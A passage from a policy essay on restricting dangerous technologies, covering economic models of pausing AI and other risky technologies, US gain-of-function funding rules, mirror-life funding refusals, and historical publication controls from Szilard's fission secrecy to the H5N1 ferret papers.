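The political harm could be far larger. Constant surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion and would leave people with unpopular opinions unable to conceal them. A world government strong enough to impose it on every country would be a single point of failure, since no rival state would remain to show that people could live differently. *AI acceleration* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls the extreme case a "world in chains", a permanent global tyranny that would end human potential much as extinction would. If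 such a tyranny destroyed as much value as all future output is worth, about $2,333 trillion in the Future of Humanity Institute's calculation, then raising its yearly chance by 0.03 percentage points, a smaller change than anyone can estimate for a political risk, would cancel the whole $700 billion gain.

Bostrom offers three replies. First, because the system would take years to build and a warning might come too late, a state could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, though he concedes that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Second, engineers could design the system so that it operates only when several independent bodies consent, and so that each official sees only what the task requires. Third, a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in panic. This last reply is the least convincing, since a government in a panic could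 also take over the careful system. Bostrom treats the possibility of a catastrophic invention as one reason in favour of such powers, to be weighed against others, and does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers overall.

Most restrictions do not require such surveillance. Inspectors can watch enrichment plants without watching households. In biology, Bostrom suggests tracking key materials, checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that buyers do not need their own machines. The objection to surveillance is strongest when the dangerous technology needs no scarce ingredient. Milder measures also protect least in those cases.

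### Models of growth, delay and risk

Several economists and philosophers have formally modeled the trade-off between benefits and danger. The delays they recommend range from none to 60 years.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to its power, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. In simplified form, a sector should switch when:

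extra output now > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × value lost if stuck

Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In one numerical example, society starts with a 20 per cent belief that a disaster is coming and expects that, if so, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the belief falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology get stuck with it. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because its potential damage grows with its power, while a short delay barely reduces the value of its distant benefits. This holds only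 when damage exceeds the technology's output. When damage is smaller, faster growth favours faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax slows adoption in every sector but cannot change which sectors adopt first. A "regulatory sandbox" can change that order by letting low-damage sectors proceed and barring the others until a set date.

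The delays are long in large part because of two assumptions. In the numerical example, the new technology is at first no more productive than the old one, so waiting initially loses no output. Evidence of harm also arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or raise the risk. The model also assumes that a sector suffers no damage if it does not adopt the technology. This fits disinformation on a social network better than terrorism, because a terrorist can attack a hospital whether or not the hospital uses the technology.

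That model also assumes that the old technology is safe for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop this assumption. In their basic model, every level of technology carries some yearly risk of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss. The total risk is each level's yearly risk multiplied by the years the world spends there, summed over all levels. Suppose a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year. The chance of catastrophe is 9.5 per cent if the world takes 50 years to pass through it, and 4.9 per cent if it takes 25. Faster progress is therefore safer, provided that a later stage is safer. Stopping makes catastrophe certain eventually, because the yearly risk never ends.

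In the model, growth also leads a sensible government to spend more on safety, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Yearly risk can therefore rise and then fall. The effect of faster growth may be small, however. In one numerical example, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 to 65.7 per cent.

All this concerns what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, which comes from being at a given level of technology. Transition risk comes from developing something new, like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn. If each experiment carries the same danger whenever it happens, going faster changes the date of a catastrophe but not its overall probability. Going faster raises that probability if running many experiments at once makes each more dangerous, and lowers it if running them together makes each less dangerous.

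The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They state that this is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since regulation is one of the main ways in which growth makes the world in their model safer. They also analyse a balanced acceleration of everything that affects risk, whereas speeding up weapons without speeding up defences can increase risk. According to a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman criticised an early version for treating safety policy as one global decision that maximises welfare. This is a serious weakness for military technology, because rival states may spend new wealth on weapons.

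Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) models how long a planner should run AI that raises growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, the answer depends crucially on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and on whether that value has a ceiling.

A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and a technology would either kill people immediately or make them permanently ten times richer. If every doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, the highest risk of death worth accepting is ln 10 ÷ (6 + ln 10), or 28 per cent. For a thousandfold increase in income, it is 54 per cent. If satisfaction instead levels off as income rises (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), the figures are 13 and 14 per cent, and even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk much above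 14 per cent. Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality, because the lives it saves then count against the lives it puts at risk.

In Bostrom's 2026 model of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the main benefit is longer life. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, raising that average to 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. But life expectancy is an average, and at a 96 per cent risk it is 56 years even though everyone would almost certainly die at once. Bostrom notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years.

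His next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the initial risk is *p*, the yearly death rate is *m*₀ before launch and *m*₁ after it, and the risk decays at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the term in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With his life expectancies, the formula gives these delays:

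| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best delay before launch is short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the research is soon finished. Discounting future years lengthens the delay, and a better quality of life after launch shortens it. If safety research works best once a capable system exists to study, the model favours building that system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years. Bostrom adds that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

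In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the dispute is about whose interests count. Bostrom's model includes only people alive now, so it counts the years they would lose to extinction but not the lives of later generations. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not defend this as the correct stance overall. In 2003 he showed that even very long delays can be right in theory if future generations count and waiting lowers the risk of extinction.

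The models also differ on what harm a year's delay would do. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it reduces output somewhat, though not at first. In Bostrom's, it means that about one living person in 40 dies. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, it adds a year of exposure to dangers that already exist. The benefits differ too. The year provides evidence about harm in the first model and safer systems in the second. It provides nothing by itself in the third, where safety comes from technology and wealth. A narrow ban on one kind of weapons research can therefore be consistent with all of them. None includes a state that secretly breaks the rules, so the models help to show how long an enforceable pause should last, but not whether anyone could enforce it.

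### Deciding early on little evidence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects every decision about restricting a technology. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, armies and consumers depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. *Radical Optionality* applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that rules made too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad design, while rules made too late may come after the chance to govern has passed.

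An alternative to restricting a technology is to let it spread and make those responsible pay for any damage. Gans finds that liability after the fact outperforms restrictions beforehand in many scenarios. Liability suits ordinary harms, where the victims can sue and the developer can pay. But once damages exceed what a company owns, the threat of a lawsuit deters it little further, and no company could pay damages of $100 trillion.

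Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. This often supports a temporary restriction over both a permanent ban and immediate release, since a government can lift a pause but cannot recall a published method. *Technology Speed Limits* describes the benefit as an option, because restraint now preserves the ability to halt later if people learn that the technology is too dangerous.

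The value of that option depends on what people learn while they wait. Suppose a technology would bring $5 trillion of benefits but has a 10 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of harm, and a two-year pause would cost $0.4 trillion. Releasing the technology now has an expected value of 5 − 2, or $3 trillion. If the pause is certain to reveal whether the danger is real, the government releases the technology only when it is safe, and the expected value is 0.9 × 5 − 0.4, or $4.1 trillion. If the pause reveals nothing and the government releases the technology anyway, the expected value is $2.6 trillion. The pause is worthwhile only if it has at least a 27 per cent chance of exposing the danger when the danger is real. A government that imposes a pause should therefore also pay for tests that would show whether to end or extend it.

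An expiry date guards against the danger that a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban, but not against the other dangers on Bostrom's list. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause on AI training, so that development resumes with a sudden jump. If a pause comes too early and yields no findings, people may also be less willing to accept a later one when it would help more.

International restrictions are also harder to make reversible than domestic ones. A legislature can renew or repeal a law in weeks, while dozens of governments may need years to renegotiate a treaty. A single party can end a treaty that needs renewal by refusing to renew it, and may be able to block the repeal of one that continues by default. Negotiators can reduce these problems by fixing the treaty's purpose for the long term and letting a technical body revise the list of restricted items, so that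 correcting a mistaken entry does not require a new treaty.

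## Withholding and steering research money

Selective funding steers research by paying for some lines of work and refusing to pay for others. It makes no research illegal, but few academic scientists can run a laboratory without grants. It is also easier to reverse than a treaty. A government can stop paying for a line of work without other states' agreement, and often without a new law, and it can start paying again the next year.

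The effect of withholding money depends on the funder's share of the field and on displacement, which is the movement of restricted work to a place or funder that the restriction does not reach. If a funder stops paying for its share *s* of the dangerous work, and a fraction *d* of that share finds other backers, the total falls by *s* × (1 − *d*). A funder that pays for 80 per cent of the work cuts the total by 60 per cent if a quarter of what it drops finds new money. One that pays for 30 per cent cuts the total by 15 per cent if half of what it drops finds new money.

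### How a funder screens out a line of research

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) shows how detailed such a scheme can become. Its main subject is gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Most such experiments are harmless. The disputed ones make a pathogen more dangerous, and the policy refuses federal money for any experiment that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

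- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or weakening a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The experiment must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

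Earlier American policies relied largely on lists of pathogens. A list is easy to apply but misses any organism that nobody thought to include. A definition based on an experiment's outcome covers new organisms, but scientists then have to predict the result that the experiment is meant to find out.

Applicants must first state in writing whether their proposal meets the definition. In doubtful cases, a committee of at least five people at the applicant's institution weighs the risks and benefits. An independent national body then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency whether the work falls under the ban. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal does not meet the definition, so if audits are random, a false statement has at least a three-in-four chance of not being audited.

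A successful applicant must follow an agreed plan to reduce the risk, and the institution checks at least once a year that they are doing so. If the work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, also sets conditions for ordinary safety by making its biosafety rules a term of its awards. Those rules now cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and a draft that NIH (2026) published in August would extend them to natural pathogens and toxins. Private funders can attach conditions too. Those that sign the *Bio Funders Compact* (2024), a pledge from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, promise to review biosecurity before making a grant and to check on the researchers afterwards.

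The penalties give the 2026 policy most of its force. After a breach, a scientist or a whole institution can lose current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for life-science money. Recipients must also confirm that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which exposes them to suits under the False Claims Act, where the government can recover three times its loss. A university with $200 million a year in federal life-science grants could lose $1 billion over five years because of a single $500,000 experiment. That risk gives it a strong reason to police the experiment closely and some reason to refuse borderline work that the policy would allow.

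The same threat lets the government learn about work it does not pay for. Any institution that receives federal life-science money must look for gain-of-function research done on its premises with money from other sources, and report it each year. The policy encourages the institution to stop such research but does not forbid it.

### The American gain-of-function rules since 2014

The United States came to this scheme by way of a narrower one. After two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets in 2011, scientists argued for years about whether anyone should pay for such work. In October 2014, a few months after accidents with anthrax and smallpox in government laboratories, the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases that coronaviruses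 cause.)

The pause stopped 21 projects at first. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH let ten of the 21 resume under this exemption, five on influenza and five on MERS, according to its director Francis Collins in 2017.

Some disputed work never fell under the pause. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation that passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. NIH instead required the researchers to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, and relied on EcoHealth to report this itself. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that these viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19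 to have caused the pandemic. In January 2025, years after the experiment, the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added another layer of review for grants to make viruses more dangerous, as *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. Under the new framework, the funding agency first judged whether a project was likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. If so, it referred the project to a committee of the health department. The committee had reviewed only three projects by early 2023. Scientists may have stopped proposing this work, or agencies may not have been referring it. The framework also made referral unlikely, because it excluded vaccine development and surveillance of natural viruses and left the first judgement to the agency considering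 the grant.

In May 2024 the White House issued a wider policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Research to develop countermeasures, such as tests of antiviral drugs, was exempt from that review, according to The Dispatch. An institution whose scientists broke the rules could lose all its federal life-science funding. The government still had no direct control over private money, but Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that it expected institutions with federal grants to oversee their privately funded scientists in a similar way.

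That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that displaced it. In its *Implementation Update* two days later, NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order treated work abroad more severely than work at home. In a June notice that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, NIH said it would end support for such research by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and would only suspend support for the rest until a new policy was ready.

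NIH had suspended 40 projects by July 2025. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's report on the new American rules, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the orders had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had performed safely for more than 40 years. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for the new restrictions had passed with nothing published, and that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky research on viruses.

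The policy appeared in July 2026, almost a year late. It differs from the 2024 version mainly by denying funding to work that the older rules would have sent for review. It also forbids federal funding for any life-science research in a country of concern, however harmless, and requires laboratories in other foreign countries to show that they meet American safety standards. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, so a scientist may use federal money to design a more dangerous virus on a computer but not to make it.

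As of December 2026, the funding ban is in force, but the system for deciding individual cases is incomplete. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the national review body exists and NIH has published its own requirements. These were due in mid-November, but NIH appears not to have issued them by early December. Universities have until mid-January to set up their review committees.

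Scientists disagree about whether the new rules aim at the right experiments. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said that the policy could end up anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, calls the policy excellent. He wants research on natural viruses to continue, but challenges opponents to name one case in which making a pathogen more dangerous helped to produce a test, drug or vaccine.

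The funding policy may block useful tuberculosis research. Researchers breed drug-resistant bacteria to learn how a drug works and how it will fail, but resistance is on the policy's list of forbidden outcomes. Reviewers are supposed to weigh possible medical benefits, so they may approve some of this work. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so stopping these projects does little to prevent a catastrophe and may delay treatments for a disease that kills over a million people a year. The rules are better suited to influenza research, because a single enhanced strain could spread around the world.

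None of the American rules has produced good evidence about safety. Officials can count the projects they stopped, but nobody knows how many experiments scientists decided not to propose, or how dangerous those would have been.

### Mirror life

Influenza laboratories already existed when the government withdrew their money. Mirror life tests whether funders can stop a field before anyone has built it.

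Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Life uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Immune defences and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise molecules largely by shape, so a mirror bacterium might evade both. It could then infect people, animals and plants and persist in soil and water.

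In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe. The J. Craig Venter Institute noted that several of the scientists had once hoped to make such organisms. Their 299-page technical report asked funders to promise not to support the work and scientists to pause it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025).

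Funders had spent little on mirror-cell research. The Congressional Research Service (2025) identified two 2019 grants from the US National Science Foundation for work towards mirror cells, together worth nearly $4 million. The European Union and China had also shown interest. BBC Science Focus reports that experts think a mirror organism would take another 10 to 30 years to build. A project that needs so much time and money is unusually vulnerable to a refusal of funding, because a group cannot easily finish it with what remains of an old grant.

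Several American funders have since confirmed that they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, or have told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Under the US policy of July 2026, the government also refuses to fund the creation of mirror organisms, which the policy counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. No government had banned the research by law when Huxiu's report appeared in September, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was wise yet. Formal rules among private funders also seem rare. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether any major international non-governmental funder will adopt a specific policy on mirror biology by the end of 2030.

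It is harder to decide at what stage of research funders should start refusing. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* recommends that research on individual mirror molecules continue, because it is valuable to basic science and does not directly enable anyone to make mirror bacteria. The molecules might also be useful as drugs. But some of this work would still make mirror bacteria easier to build. A working mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would help chemists make such drugs and would remove one of the main obstacles to building the bacteria. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation that grew out of the warning, cautioned that other kinds of research might inadvertently make mirror bacteria easier to create. If a funder refuses only the final step, others may already have paid for the earlier ones.

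So far the refusals seem to be holding, but mirror life is an easy case. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts it with nuclear explosives, which gave states a strategic advantage and some people once hoped to use for excavation. Mirror bacteria have few apparent benefits, so no industry or army is asking for them, and the scientists best placed to make them are among those who want them stopped. Enriched uranium and advanced AI are harder to restrict because they have powerful customers.

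### When other money replaces the grant

American limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research are an example of restricting work that many people want. These cells can turn into any tissue in the body, and scientists first obtained them by destroying human embryos. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes how in 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that harmed embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed funding for work on 61 existing cell lines, but not on new ones. The objection was moral and had nothing to do with weapons, but the funder faced the same problem of stopping research that patients, companies and some governments wanted.

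Private donors kept funding the research, and several states began funding it to keep scientists from moving abroad. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion over about ten years, or roughly $300 million a year, when NIH was spending about $40 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. But lawsuits held up most of California's money until 2007, and many laboratories had to buy a second set of equipment because they couldn't use federally funded equipment on the restricted cells. President Obama lifted the 2001 limits in 2009. The limits had delayed and complicated the research for a few years, but it continued in the United States and elsewhere.

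Governments have also used money to stop skills from spreading. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow that paid the scientists to do civilian research at home. It made its first grants in 1994, and a sister centre opened in Ukraine. With a steady income close to their families, the scientists had less reason to accept foreign offers, even as the rouble collapsed.

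The best evidence that the grants worked comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and scientists with Western grants were less likely to say so. But the survey recorded intentions rather than moves, and scientists who applied for Western grants may already have been less inclined to work for such states. The money also often went to people other than the weapons scientists it was meant for. American auditors found in 2007 that more than half of some 6,450 scientists in one parallel programme had not claimed any weapons experience. The arrangement also depended on the host government's support. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

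### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

A funder can also try to speed up protective technologies or slow down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. This is Bostrom's idea of differential technology development, which Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned into advice for governments, companies and philanthropists in *Differential technology development*. They describe three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology makes the risky one less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station. A defensive technology protects people from the harm, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger, and they use low-emission energy to show how developing a substitute earlier can reduce a risk.

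Sandberg starts from Bostrom's pessimistic conjecture that every important capability will eventually be achieved if science continues. If that is right, refusing to fund research can only delay a capability. But the order of inventions can still matter a great deal. Science did not require Europeans to begin long sea voyages before physicians developed vaccines, and Sandberg thinks that having vaccines first would have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

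The benefit of withholding and steering research money depends on how much it shortens the gap between a danger's arrival and that of its defence. Suppose someone could make a new pathogen from 2035, a defence will be ready in 2045, and each unprotected year carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. If funders delay the pathogen by three years and bring the defence forward by four, the gap shrinks to three years and the risk falls to 3 per cent.

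Delaying the pathogen by a year closes the gap as much as getting the vaccine a year earlier, but a single funder can rely only on the earlier vaccine. A dangerous technology arrives when the fastest group finishes, whoever pays for it. If a rival funder makes the pathogen possible in 2036, the three-year delay shrinks to one year and the risk is 4.9 per cent. The four years gained on the vaccine remain, because they don't depend on other funders' cooperation. This is a strong reason to spend on protection when other funders may not join in refusing to pay for dangerous research. Sandberg also thinks that speeding up protective technology deserves more study than slowing down other technologies.

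Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. They find that both are sometimes possible. Foresight is easier when the danger follows from basic science, as with mirror life, than when it depends on how people will use a general tool.

Sandberg draws lessons from past bans, none of them completely effective and most of them on technologies less dangerous than weapons. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can both decide and enforce. Few people wanted human reproductive cloning, for example, and most countries banned it with little difficulty. Bans tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, or when the rewards are great. American attempts to limit encryption in the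 1990s failed because people could copy the code across borders. Sandberg also finds that research is easier to restrict than the finished technology, since scientists usually work in the open and want both grants and reputation.

Funders who take this approach cannot always tell protective work from risky work, and officials may label a technology protective because they already want to fund it. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore offer the approach as one consideration among several, and do not intend it to replace broader oversight of research.

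### Who can do without the money

Withholding grants has the least effect on organisations that do not need them. Military laboratories get their money from defence budgets, which are often secret, so a refusal by a civilian research council does not affect them. The 2026 American policy does apply to the government's own laboratories, and it offers a fast review of disputed work that is critical to national security. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the government has withheld money from its own laboratories.

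Rich private laboratories are harder to influence through funding than universities. The 2026 policy only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal money to follow its rules, and warns that those that don't may be less likely to get such money later. A company that does not want federal money can ignore the warning. Even inside a university, money is hard to trace. In 2022 a Boston University team combined the outer protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the Covid-19 virus. NIH asked why nobody had told it beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself, although NIH grants had supported some of the tools. One wealthy donor could pay for experiments like this, but probably not for the decades of work needed to make a mirror cell.

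The White House accepts that stopping all such research by American organisations would take a new law, and a working group is considering how to cover private money. Governments can restrict private payments by law. Sandberg cites a 2006 American law that stopped banks from processing payments to gambling websites, which kept the market small although some people got round it. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American investors from buying stakes in Chinese companies doing certain biotechnology work, according to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Treasury Department And China’s MOFCOM Propose Restrictions On Biotechnology Transactions* (2026). The proposal concerns competition and national security more than dangerous experiments, and Chinese investors could still replace the money.

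A foreign funder has the least leverage over states that pay for their own science. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that the United States should work with scientific powers such as China from the start, because an effort among allies alone could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent. Cutting a foreign laboratory's grant also gives up the conditions attached to it. The Wuhan Institute of Virology received about $600,000 of American money over five years through EcoHealth Alliance. When NIH asked for its laboratory notebooks, the institute did not hand them over, and in 2023 the US government barred it from federal funding for ten years. The institute belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and could continue with state money, while NIH no longer had a grant it could use to press for the notebooks.

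## Controls on dual-use experiments and their publication

A legal rule that applies to the experiment itself binds even a laboratory that can ignore funders because it needs no outside grant. Governments can apply such a rule before a project starts, when a scientist orders materials, or when the results are ready to publish. The earliest attempts at control had no legal force and relied on scientists who foresaw a danger trying to persuade one another to stop or to keep quiet.

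### Szilard and the fission papers

Leo Szilard began asking for secrecy soon after he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found the idea of secrecy alien to science.

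In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits, a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" to the suggestion that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. On 2 February Szilard made the same suggestion in a letter to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, and said that a cable would follow if Szilard's colleagues agreed.

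By mid-March the Paris and Columbia groups had each found that fission releases neutrons. Joliot's team, which had received no cable, published its findings. The Columbia physicists submitted their papers the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to accept a majority decision, and he asked the journal to hold the papers. At the end of the month Szilard's circle cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers so that journals could record who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

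Szilard won over most of the people he needed. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that anyone could keep the secret. Joliot refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account, traced his refusal to a single letter already printed in an American journal. Weart, who read the telegrams and drew on interviews, found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science. If anyone broke the pact, his team might lose priority, and with it the money for work on nuclear power. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees with little standing. He also cited an American press report that seemed to show the secret was already out, although it concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron.

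On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One warned the British government, three others wrote to German ministries, and official uranium research began in both countries.

Szilard kept trying, and in early 1940 he withheld his own paper on reactor design. A senior colleague persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In June two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards plutonium without seeing its connection to bombs, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him every paper on fission, and a committee of physicists decided by post which ones to hold. It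 promised authors that held papers would eventually be published with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

The carbon measurement is the best evidence that the secrecy mattered. German scientists measured carbon themselves later in 1940, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing the measurement might have changed the course of the war. That may be too strong, since Germany put far less money and labour into its project than the United States did, and a correct measurement would not have supplied either. The effect of the secrecy also depended on a German mistake that nobody could have planned.

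### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments, including any that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. Nobody could enforce the request, but scientists seem to have followed it.

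In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. NIH turned these principles into rules for its grant-holders in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further with a 1977 ordinance that applied to all recombinant DNA research in the city, including work funded by companies.

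Scientists gave up much less under the moratorium than Szilard had asked them to. It lasted seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment and stopped competitors at the same time, so nobody fell behind by complying. It also dealt with the risk of accidents. The organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda, and Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use the same techniques.

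### The bird-flu papers

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 60 per cent of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. That year Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, each submitted a paper on a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do.

In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never made such a request before and could not enforce it. Its members feared that a hostile group or a careless laboratory would copy the experiments. Opponents replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and that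 Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference. They also doubted the details would stay secret once every influenza specialist with a good reason to see them had a copy.

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this work, which they later extended to a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable system for sharing the details selectively. In March the advisory board examined revised versions and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died.

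The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, under European rules written mainly for dual-use goods. He called this censorship, but applied for the licence and received it in April. Both papers had appeared by the end of June. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether a government may treat publication as an export.

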